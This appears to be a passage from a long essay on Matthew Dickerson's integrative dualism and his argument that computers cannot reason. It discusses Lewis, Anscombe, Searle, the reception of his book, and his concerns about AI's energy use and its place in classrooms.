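Dickerson writes that even the most committed deniers of a spiritual reality "cannot actually live, speak, and write consistently" as if free will, creativity and heroism were false. Skinner is probably his best example. In one book, Skinner told people that they are not autonomous and also urged them to redesign their surroundings. But he could answer that a book is one more influence on behaviour, and that he wrote his for that purpose. Dennett has an easier answer, because he believed in free will and could praise a rescuer without contradicting himself.

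Even if nobody can stop believing in free will, the belief may be false. In one optical illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. The AI and Faith reviewer asks whether it makes sense that a deterministic universe would produce creatures with such a deep and mistaken belief in their own freedom. It might, because an animal that treats its options as open will compare them before it acts, and that could help it survive whether or not the options are open.

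Russell thought the way people act supported his view. The same review quotes him as finding it "quite clear that nobody believes" in free will any more, which exaggerates at least as much as Dickerson's claim does. People hold a drunk driver responsible, but they also expect alcohol to affect how he drives. We can't deliberate without treating our choices as real, which puts some burden on those who say they aren't. But it doesn't show that a choice must come from something non-physical, which Dickerson's argument requires.

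### Integrative dualism

Dickerson's alternative is integrative dualism, the position that body and spirit are distinct, closely united and both good. He calls them "metaphysically distinct from each other, and yet intimately related" in a passage that Glenn Kreider quotes in Dallas Theological Seminary's *The Mind and the Machine*.

Dickerson wants to separate his view from two older ones. The first is René Descartes's view that the mind is a thinking thing that takes up no space and the body is a kind of machine. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who taught Daniel Dennett at Oxford, mocked this picture as "a ghost in the machine", a phrase that the essay *Daniel Dennett's Choice* recalls. The second is Gnosticism, a name for several ancient religious movements, many of which regarded the physical world as a mistake and hoped to escape it.

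Dickerson thinks God made the body and that it is good, and he objects to Kurzweil for much the same reason that he objects to the Gnostics. Kurzweil starts from the belief that only physical things exist, but ends up wanting to leave the body behind and live in virtual worlds. Dickerson argues that people who no longer need to eat or breathe won't look after soil and air. As evidence of the "underlying agenda", he quotes Kurzweil's remark that we had better get rid of traces of the old world before entering a new one. The remark proves little because, as Dickerson acknowledges, Kurzweil was talking about making virtual reality more convincing. Dickerson also accepts that many physicalists would be as appalled by Kurzweil's future as he is.

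The contrast with Descartes is less clear. Descartes also thought that mind and body were closely joined, and said that he wasn't in his body merely as a sailor is in a ship. Dickerson values the body more than Descartes did, but he agrees that body and spirit are different kinds of thing. He therefore faces the question Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes in 1643 about how something non-physical can move something physical.

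The rescuer's legs move because his muscles contract, and his muscles contract because nerve cells fire. If his spirit made the difference, something in that chain happened that the physical causes alone would not have produced. Physicalists deny that this ever happens, because they accept causal closure, the principle that every physical event has only physical causes. Dickerson answers that causal closure is a philosophical assumption that scientists often mistake for a result. He has a point, because no experiment could check every event in the universe, and anyone who believes that God made the world already believes that something non-physical can affect matter. But rejecting causal closure only makes it possible for the spirit to act, and doesn't explain where in the brain it acts or how.

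In the *Introduction*, Dickerson says that neuroscience is irrelevant to whether humans are computers, because studying the brain can't reveal whether there is anything beyond it. But if a spirit moves the body, some nerve cells must behave differently from how physics and chemistry alone would lead us to expect, and neuroscientists could in principle look for that difference. Failing to find it wouldn't disprove spirits, but it would count against spirits that move the body, which are the kind Dickerson's argument needs.

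Dickerson rejects chance as a basis for free will, but a spirit's choices raise the same problem. If the rescuer's character and reasons settled what his spirit chose, his choice had sufficient causes, though non-physical ones. If they didn't, it is hard to see what besides luck made him run in instead of staying outside. Believers in undetermined free will usually reply that a person can simply *be* the cause of a choice, but a physicalist might ask why a living body couldn't be one too.

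Dickerson writes in his High Calling essay that Christians "of course" reject physicalism. Most have, and *Should Christians Be Physicalists?*, Christianity Today's critical review of a book by Joel Green, says that dualism was virtually the unanimous Christian view until at least the 19th century. But Green is a Christian who argues against dualism, and Keith Hess, reviewing a collection of essays critical of Christian physicalism, describes a continuing debate over doctrines such as the resurrection. Someone could therefore accept Dickerson's religion and his concern for the body without believing in a separate spirit.

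### Reception

In 2011, Publishers Weekly called *The Mind and the Machine* a "complex, thoughtful book". The warmest praise came from people who already shared many of Dickerson's beliefs. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro, who wrote the book's 2017 foreword, had heard him lecture on Tolkien in 2012 and thought it the best lecture he had ever attended. He credits Dickerson with seeking "a middle way" between thinkers who put the mind above the body and those who attend only to the body, and with having mastered the best of contemporary philosophy. The claim of mastery is generous, since the introduction contains little about compatibilism, a view that many contemporary philosophers hold. Derek Schuurman, a Christian computer scientist, calls the book the best he has found on the subject in a comment on the Lutterworth Press page.

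Kurzweil's own website, the Kurzweil Library, also listed the book under "good books" a month after publication (*The Mind and the Machine*, 2011). It used Amazon's description, so the listing is little evidence that Kurzweil was persuaded.

Most of the scholarly attention came from religious journals. *Reviews in Religion and Theology* reviewed the first edition in Nolan (2013), *The Mind and the Machine*, and the British edition in *The Mind and the Machine* (2018). A journal devoted to C. S. Lewis published Visala (2014), *Review of The Mind and the Machine*. Kreider, writing for Dallas Theological Seminary, finds the book helpful for understanding physicalism and the mind-body debate. He mistakenly attributes to Kurzweil a sentence about getting rid of our biological minds, which is Dickerson's own summary of where such thinking leads. His main reservation is about the second half, where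 he expects many readers to want more on Scripture and Christian tradition.

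## Whether computers can reason, and his views on AI

Dickerson has turned the argument about reason in *The Mind and the Machine* into a lecture, which he called "Can Computers Reason (and Enjoy Sex)?" at Corban University, a Christian university in Oregon. He gave a talk with almost the same title at Taylor University in 2016, and his interviewer for Fellowship and Fairydust remembers him answering no to both questions. According to the University of Waterloo's *Debate* (2017), he debated whether the mind is a machine on 28 September 2017. McEwan had announced the event in *Is the Mind a Machine?* as a dialogue between Christian and naturalistic perspectives. Dickerson's opponent was Jeff Orchard, a computer scientist who studies how neurons compute.

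### The lecture

At Corban, Dickerson was arguing against Kurzweil. As The Hilltop, a Corban campus publication, reported the lecture, his reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Computers follow instructions and can't tell good ones from bad, so they can't reason.
2. If humans are computers, humans can't reason either.
3. Humans do reason.
4. So humans are not computers.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and step 3 is hard to deny, since anyone who argues against it is reasoning. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 1. Kurzweil has no grounds to accept that step, because he thinks a human being *is* a computer that reasons. Someone could similarly argue that no mammal lays eggs, and that the platypus therefore isn't a mammal. The logic is fine, but anyone who thinks the platypus is a mammal will reject the first premise.

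Dickerson therefore needs support for step 1 that his opponents would accept, and he may have found it in Dawkins. *Physicalism and Reason*, a Reasons for God blog post about a version of the lecture given at MIT, quotes Dawkins comparing computers to well-drilled soldiers who can't tell whether an instruction will do good or harm. The Hilltop's summary of Dickerson uses nearly the same words. Dawkins was explaining why computers catch viruses, and went on to say that children pick up religion in a similar way, by trusting whatever their parents tell them. The blogger asks how Dawkins's atheism is any different on this account, since physical causes put it in his brain too.

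This is a fair question to put to Dawkins, but Dickerson's remark about ordinary software doesn't show that no computer could judge anything. Antivirus software examines other programs and blocks those that look harmful. The processor carries out every instruction without evaluating it, yet the software as a whole sorts good instructions from bad, if imperfectly. Similarly, a person can judge things even though a single nerve cell can't. Dickerson could answer that programmers decided what the software should count as harmful, so the judgement was theirs. That argument is better than the one about obedience, but it depends on where a computer's standards come from, and it is weaker against systems that learn.

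### Causes and grounds

Dickerson's other argument, which philosophers call the argument from reason, doesn't depend on computers. It holds that if physical causes alone produce our beliefs, we have no grounds to trust our reasoning. *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason* gives examples going back to Arthur Balfour in 1879. C. S. Lewis put forward the most famous version in *Miracles* (1947), where he first had to show that something exists outside the chain of natural causes and chose rational thought. In a passage that appears in Philosophy Now's *Reason as a Universal Constant*, he says rational thought is related to nature as someone's understanding of a machine is related to the machine, not as the machine's parts are related to each other.

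Lewis's argument relies on two meanings of "because". "The trout died because the water got too warm" gives a cause. "The water must have got too warm, because the trout died" gives a ground, or reason for believing something. According to the blogger at Reasons for God, Dickerson said at MIT that reasoning requires "ground-consequent" relationships, while physicalism allows only cause and effect. The blogger then quotes Lewis on the distinction. The blogger may have chosen the quotation himself, but "ground-consequent" is Lewis's term, so Dickerson was very probably drawing on *Miracles*.

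The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe answered Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club in 1948. She argued that causes and grounds aren't rivals, because they answer different questions. For example, a biologist might find dead trout, check a thermometer and conclude that the water was too warm. A complete account of her nerve cells might explain how she came to believe this, but whether she was right to believe it depends on the trout and the thermometer, and nothing about her nerve cells makes that evidence bad. An essay for Internet Infidels, a website critical of religion, sums up the objection as a question: why can't one process be both a chain of natural causes and a logical argument?

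Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. He changed its title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism", and, as *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) explains, he replaced "irrational" with "nonrational" because Anscombe had objected that he confused the two. A fever that makes someone see spiders is an irrational cause of a belief in spiders, but an ordinary brain process is only nonrational. The Internet Infidels essay treats the revision as a retreat. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, compared the texts and concluded that Lewis kept his whole position and used Anscombe's criticism to argue for it better.

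The new title claims less, but Smilde seems right that the argument improved. Lewis now pointed out that good grounds exist for many things nobody believes. A ground can explain the biologist's belief only if *seeing* it made a difference to what she thought, and Lewis couldn't see how it would if earlier physical events were already enough to produce the belief.

Dickerson needs this later version. The blogger presents "everything is governed by cause and effect" and "our brains respond to logic" as contradictory, but Anscombe denied that they are. Neither the blogger nor The Hilltop's reporter mentions Anscombe or any reply to her from Dickerson.

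An essay from Pints with Jack (2023) describes a possible reply even to the revised argument. The philosopher David Kyle Johnson appeals to mind-brain identity, the theory that mental events are brain events. If so, the biologist's seeing the evidence is one of the physical causes of her belief, so it does affect what she believes. The essay expresses doubt that this saves naturalism. A second Internet Infidels essay criticizes Lewis more harshly, attributing the failure of his revised argument to misunderstandings of evolution and the philosophy of mind.

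The identity theory is also a problem for an argument in Dickerson's book. Dickerson observes, in a passage quoted in Kreider's review for Dallas Theological Seminary, that people normally act as though their beliefs could have physical effects. He concludes that "we must affirm the existence of something more than physical nature". The observation is surely correct. My belief that it's raining makes me pick up an umbrella. But someone who thinks the belief is a state of my brain would expect that too. Dickerson's conclusion follows only if beliefs are non-physical to begin with.

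A harder problem is how a belief, as a pattern of electrical activity, can be about rain, and how its being about rain can make me reach for an umbrella. Many philosophers have looked to computers for help with this. Metanexus' *Materialism, Mind, and Meaning* explains the idea using soundness proofs. Take a program with one rule: whenever its list contains "if P then Q" and also "P", it adds "Q". The program only matches the shapes of the symbols, whatever P stands for. A logician can still prove that if everything on the original list was true, everything the program adds will be true. So each new line has good grounds as well as physical causes.

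Dickerson has spent his career on results like this. His neighbour search runs on a machine that has no understanding of maps, and it finds the right points because he and his colleagues proved that it would. He could say that the people who wrote the proof supplied the understanding, but then the example shows only that someone has to understand, and leaves open whether a physical brain could do so.

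### What would happen to science

Dickerson thinks physicalism also undermines science, and he calls this its most surprising consequence. According to AI and Faith's reviewer, the argument is that if earlier causes determine our thoughts, then "reason" is just a psychological tendency to believe certain things, which undermines science because scientists rely on reason.

This seems to get the relation between reason and freedom wrong. A thermometer is useful because the temperature determines its reading. Someone who sees that A and C both equal B can't choose to believe that A and C differ, and nobody would call her more rational if she could. For science to work, evidence must help determine what scientists believe.

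Dickerson could still ask why brains shaped by evolution should follow the evidence. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga centres his version of the argument on this question, arguing that natural selection rewards useful behaviour whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. Truth and usefulness mostly go together in beliefs about rivers and predators, but the link is looser in quantum physics, where a physicalist has to appeal to instruments, experiments and other people's criticism. Dickerson's answer comes in a later chapter, listed on the Lutterworth Press contents page as "A Biblical Defense of Reason and Science". A creator who wanted people to understand the world would explain why they can. But Dickerson has to use his reason to reach that conclusion, so he, like a physicalist, can't establish that reason is trustworthy without trusting it first.

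### Machines that learn

According to The Hilltop, Dickerson said that computers follow "preprogrammed instructions". This describes his own algorithms well, but not a system like ChatGPT. Nobody writes rules for how it should answer a question about trout. Its developers start with a network containing a huge number of adjustable values, and a training program alters them little by little until the network gets better at predicting text. The result still runs as an algorithm, one exact step after another, so Dickerson can say that it follows instructions, but it is harder for him to say that a programmer made its judgements.

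These systems have also done research in Dickerson's own field, computer science. Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the other. Roughly, it states that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where every solution breaks nearly all of them. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Nobody would doubt that a graduate student who wrote such a proof could reason.

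Dickerson told AI and Faith that "Can computers reason?" and "Are computers creative?" are philosophical questions, and that nobody can answer them by pointing to a particular system such as ChatGPT. He has a point, because two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it reasons if they disagree about what reasoning is. A pocket calculator gets its sums right without knowing what a number is, and harder sums wouldn't change that. Lewis distinguished working through a proof step by step from seeing that a step is true. Someone who shares Lewis's view could accept a computer's proof as correct and original, and still hold that the computer didn't see that any of the steps were true.

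Searle makes a similar point in his best-known thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back sensible answers, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Tom Pashby, a visiting philosopher at Middlebury, Dickerson's own college, disagreed in a talk there. Pashby argued that language models aren't the rule-followers Searle had in mind, because they learn from the way people actually use language. He said the best evidence that computers can get from symbols to meanings is how well systems like Claude Code interpret and write programs. He concluded that these models think, but rejected the suggestion that they are conscious. His contrast with rule-following is open to question, since a language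 model runs on processors that follow rules. But he and Dickerson have a more basic disagreement about whether the performance of an actual system can be evidence at all.

If, as Dickerson holds, no particular system can show that computers reason, then none can show that they don't, and he can't use the obedience of word processors and spreadsheets as evidence for step 1. He would have to support that premise with an account of what reasoning is. He would also have to explain how he knows that his students reason, since he judges them by what they say and write. Presumably he would say that they are human like him, and that he knows from his own case what happens when a human follows an argument.

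Evidence could still bear on some of his reasons, even if it can't settle a definition. A computer's proof that uses a construction new to specialists counts against the idea that computers only give back what programmers put in. A teacher who suspects a student of memorising a proof can change one of the assumptions and see whether the student's conclusion changes as it should, and anyone can test an AI system the same way. A system that passed such tests across many subjects would be responding to grounds, which physical causes can't do according to the argument from reason. If systems kept failing however developers built and trained them, that would be some evidence for Dickerson's view. If a system passed, he could reply that it still lacked real understanding. But if that understanding makes no detectable difference, it is hard to see how he could learn from any computer's behaviour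 whether it understands, or why he is so confident that none do.

Dickerson may have a stronger case on the other half of his lecture title, about sex, though The Hilltop's reporter doesn't explain what he said about it. Enjoying anything requires conscious experience, and proving a theorem is much weaker evidence of conscious experience than of reasoning. The Metanexus essay concedes that even philosophers who think the brain reasons by being a computer consider the theory incomplete, because it doesn't explain why we have experiences.

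### Energy, classrooms and responsibility

Dickerson's practical concerns about AI are mostly separate from this dispute. In the undated AI and Faith interview, the open problem he discussed longest was the environmental harm computing does: the energy computers use, the mining of metals to make them, and the disposal of old electronics. He said, without giving figures, that AI makes all of these worse by relying on huge amounts of data. He thought computer scientists gave the subject very little attention, and that many became uncomfortable when anyone raised it because they might be partly to blame.

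He also expected ChatGPT to raise ethical questions in classrooms at Middlebury and elsewhere, but did not say what the college should do. The college has since taken up both subjects. Middlebury College's *2025 Clifford Symposium AI Unboxed* (2025) included a faculty panel on AI in teaching and a session on AI and the climate. VTDigger's *Research at Middlebury College reveals nuanced story about artificial intelligence use* (2026) covered a survey of Middlebury students that distinguished uses of AI that help students learn from uses that save them effort.

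Dickerson advises his students to think carefully about which technologies they help develop, and not to let pay and the job market decide where they work. This fits his belief that people are responsible for their choices, although a physicalist teacher could give the same advice.

He has advised AI and Faith since 2019 and credits it with part of his growing effort to bring ethics into his computing courses. He found it useful to hear from people of other religious traditions and from people who hold what he called "the materialist faith" of much of academia. He thinks nobody can answer an ethical question without starting from some values, so people's beliefs affect what they decide about AI. He said he lacked the formal training in ethics to contribute much to the group's discussions.

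Web and news searches found no statement by Dickerson on AI risk or regulation from 2024 to 2026. His views on reasoning aren't enough to predict what he would say, because a system could do great harm without reasoning in his sense of the word.
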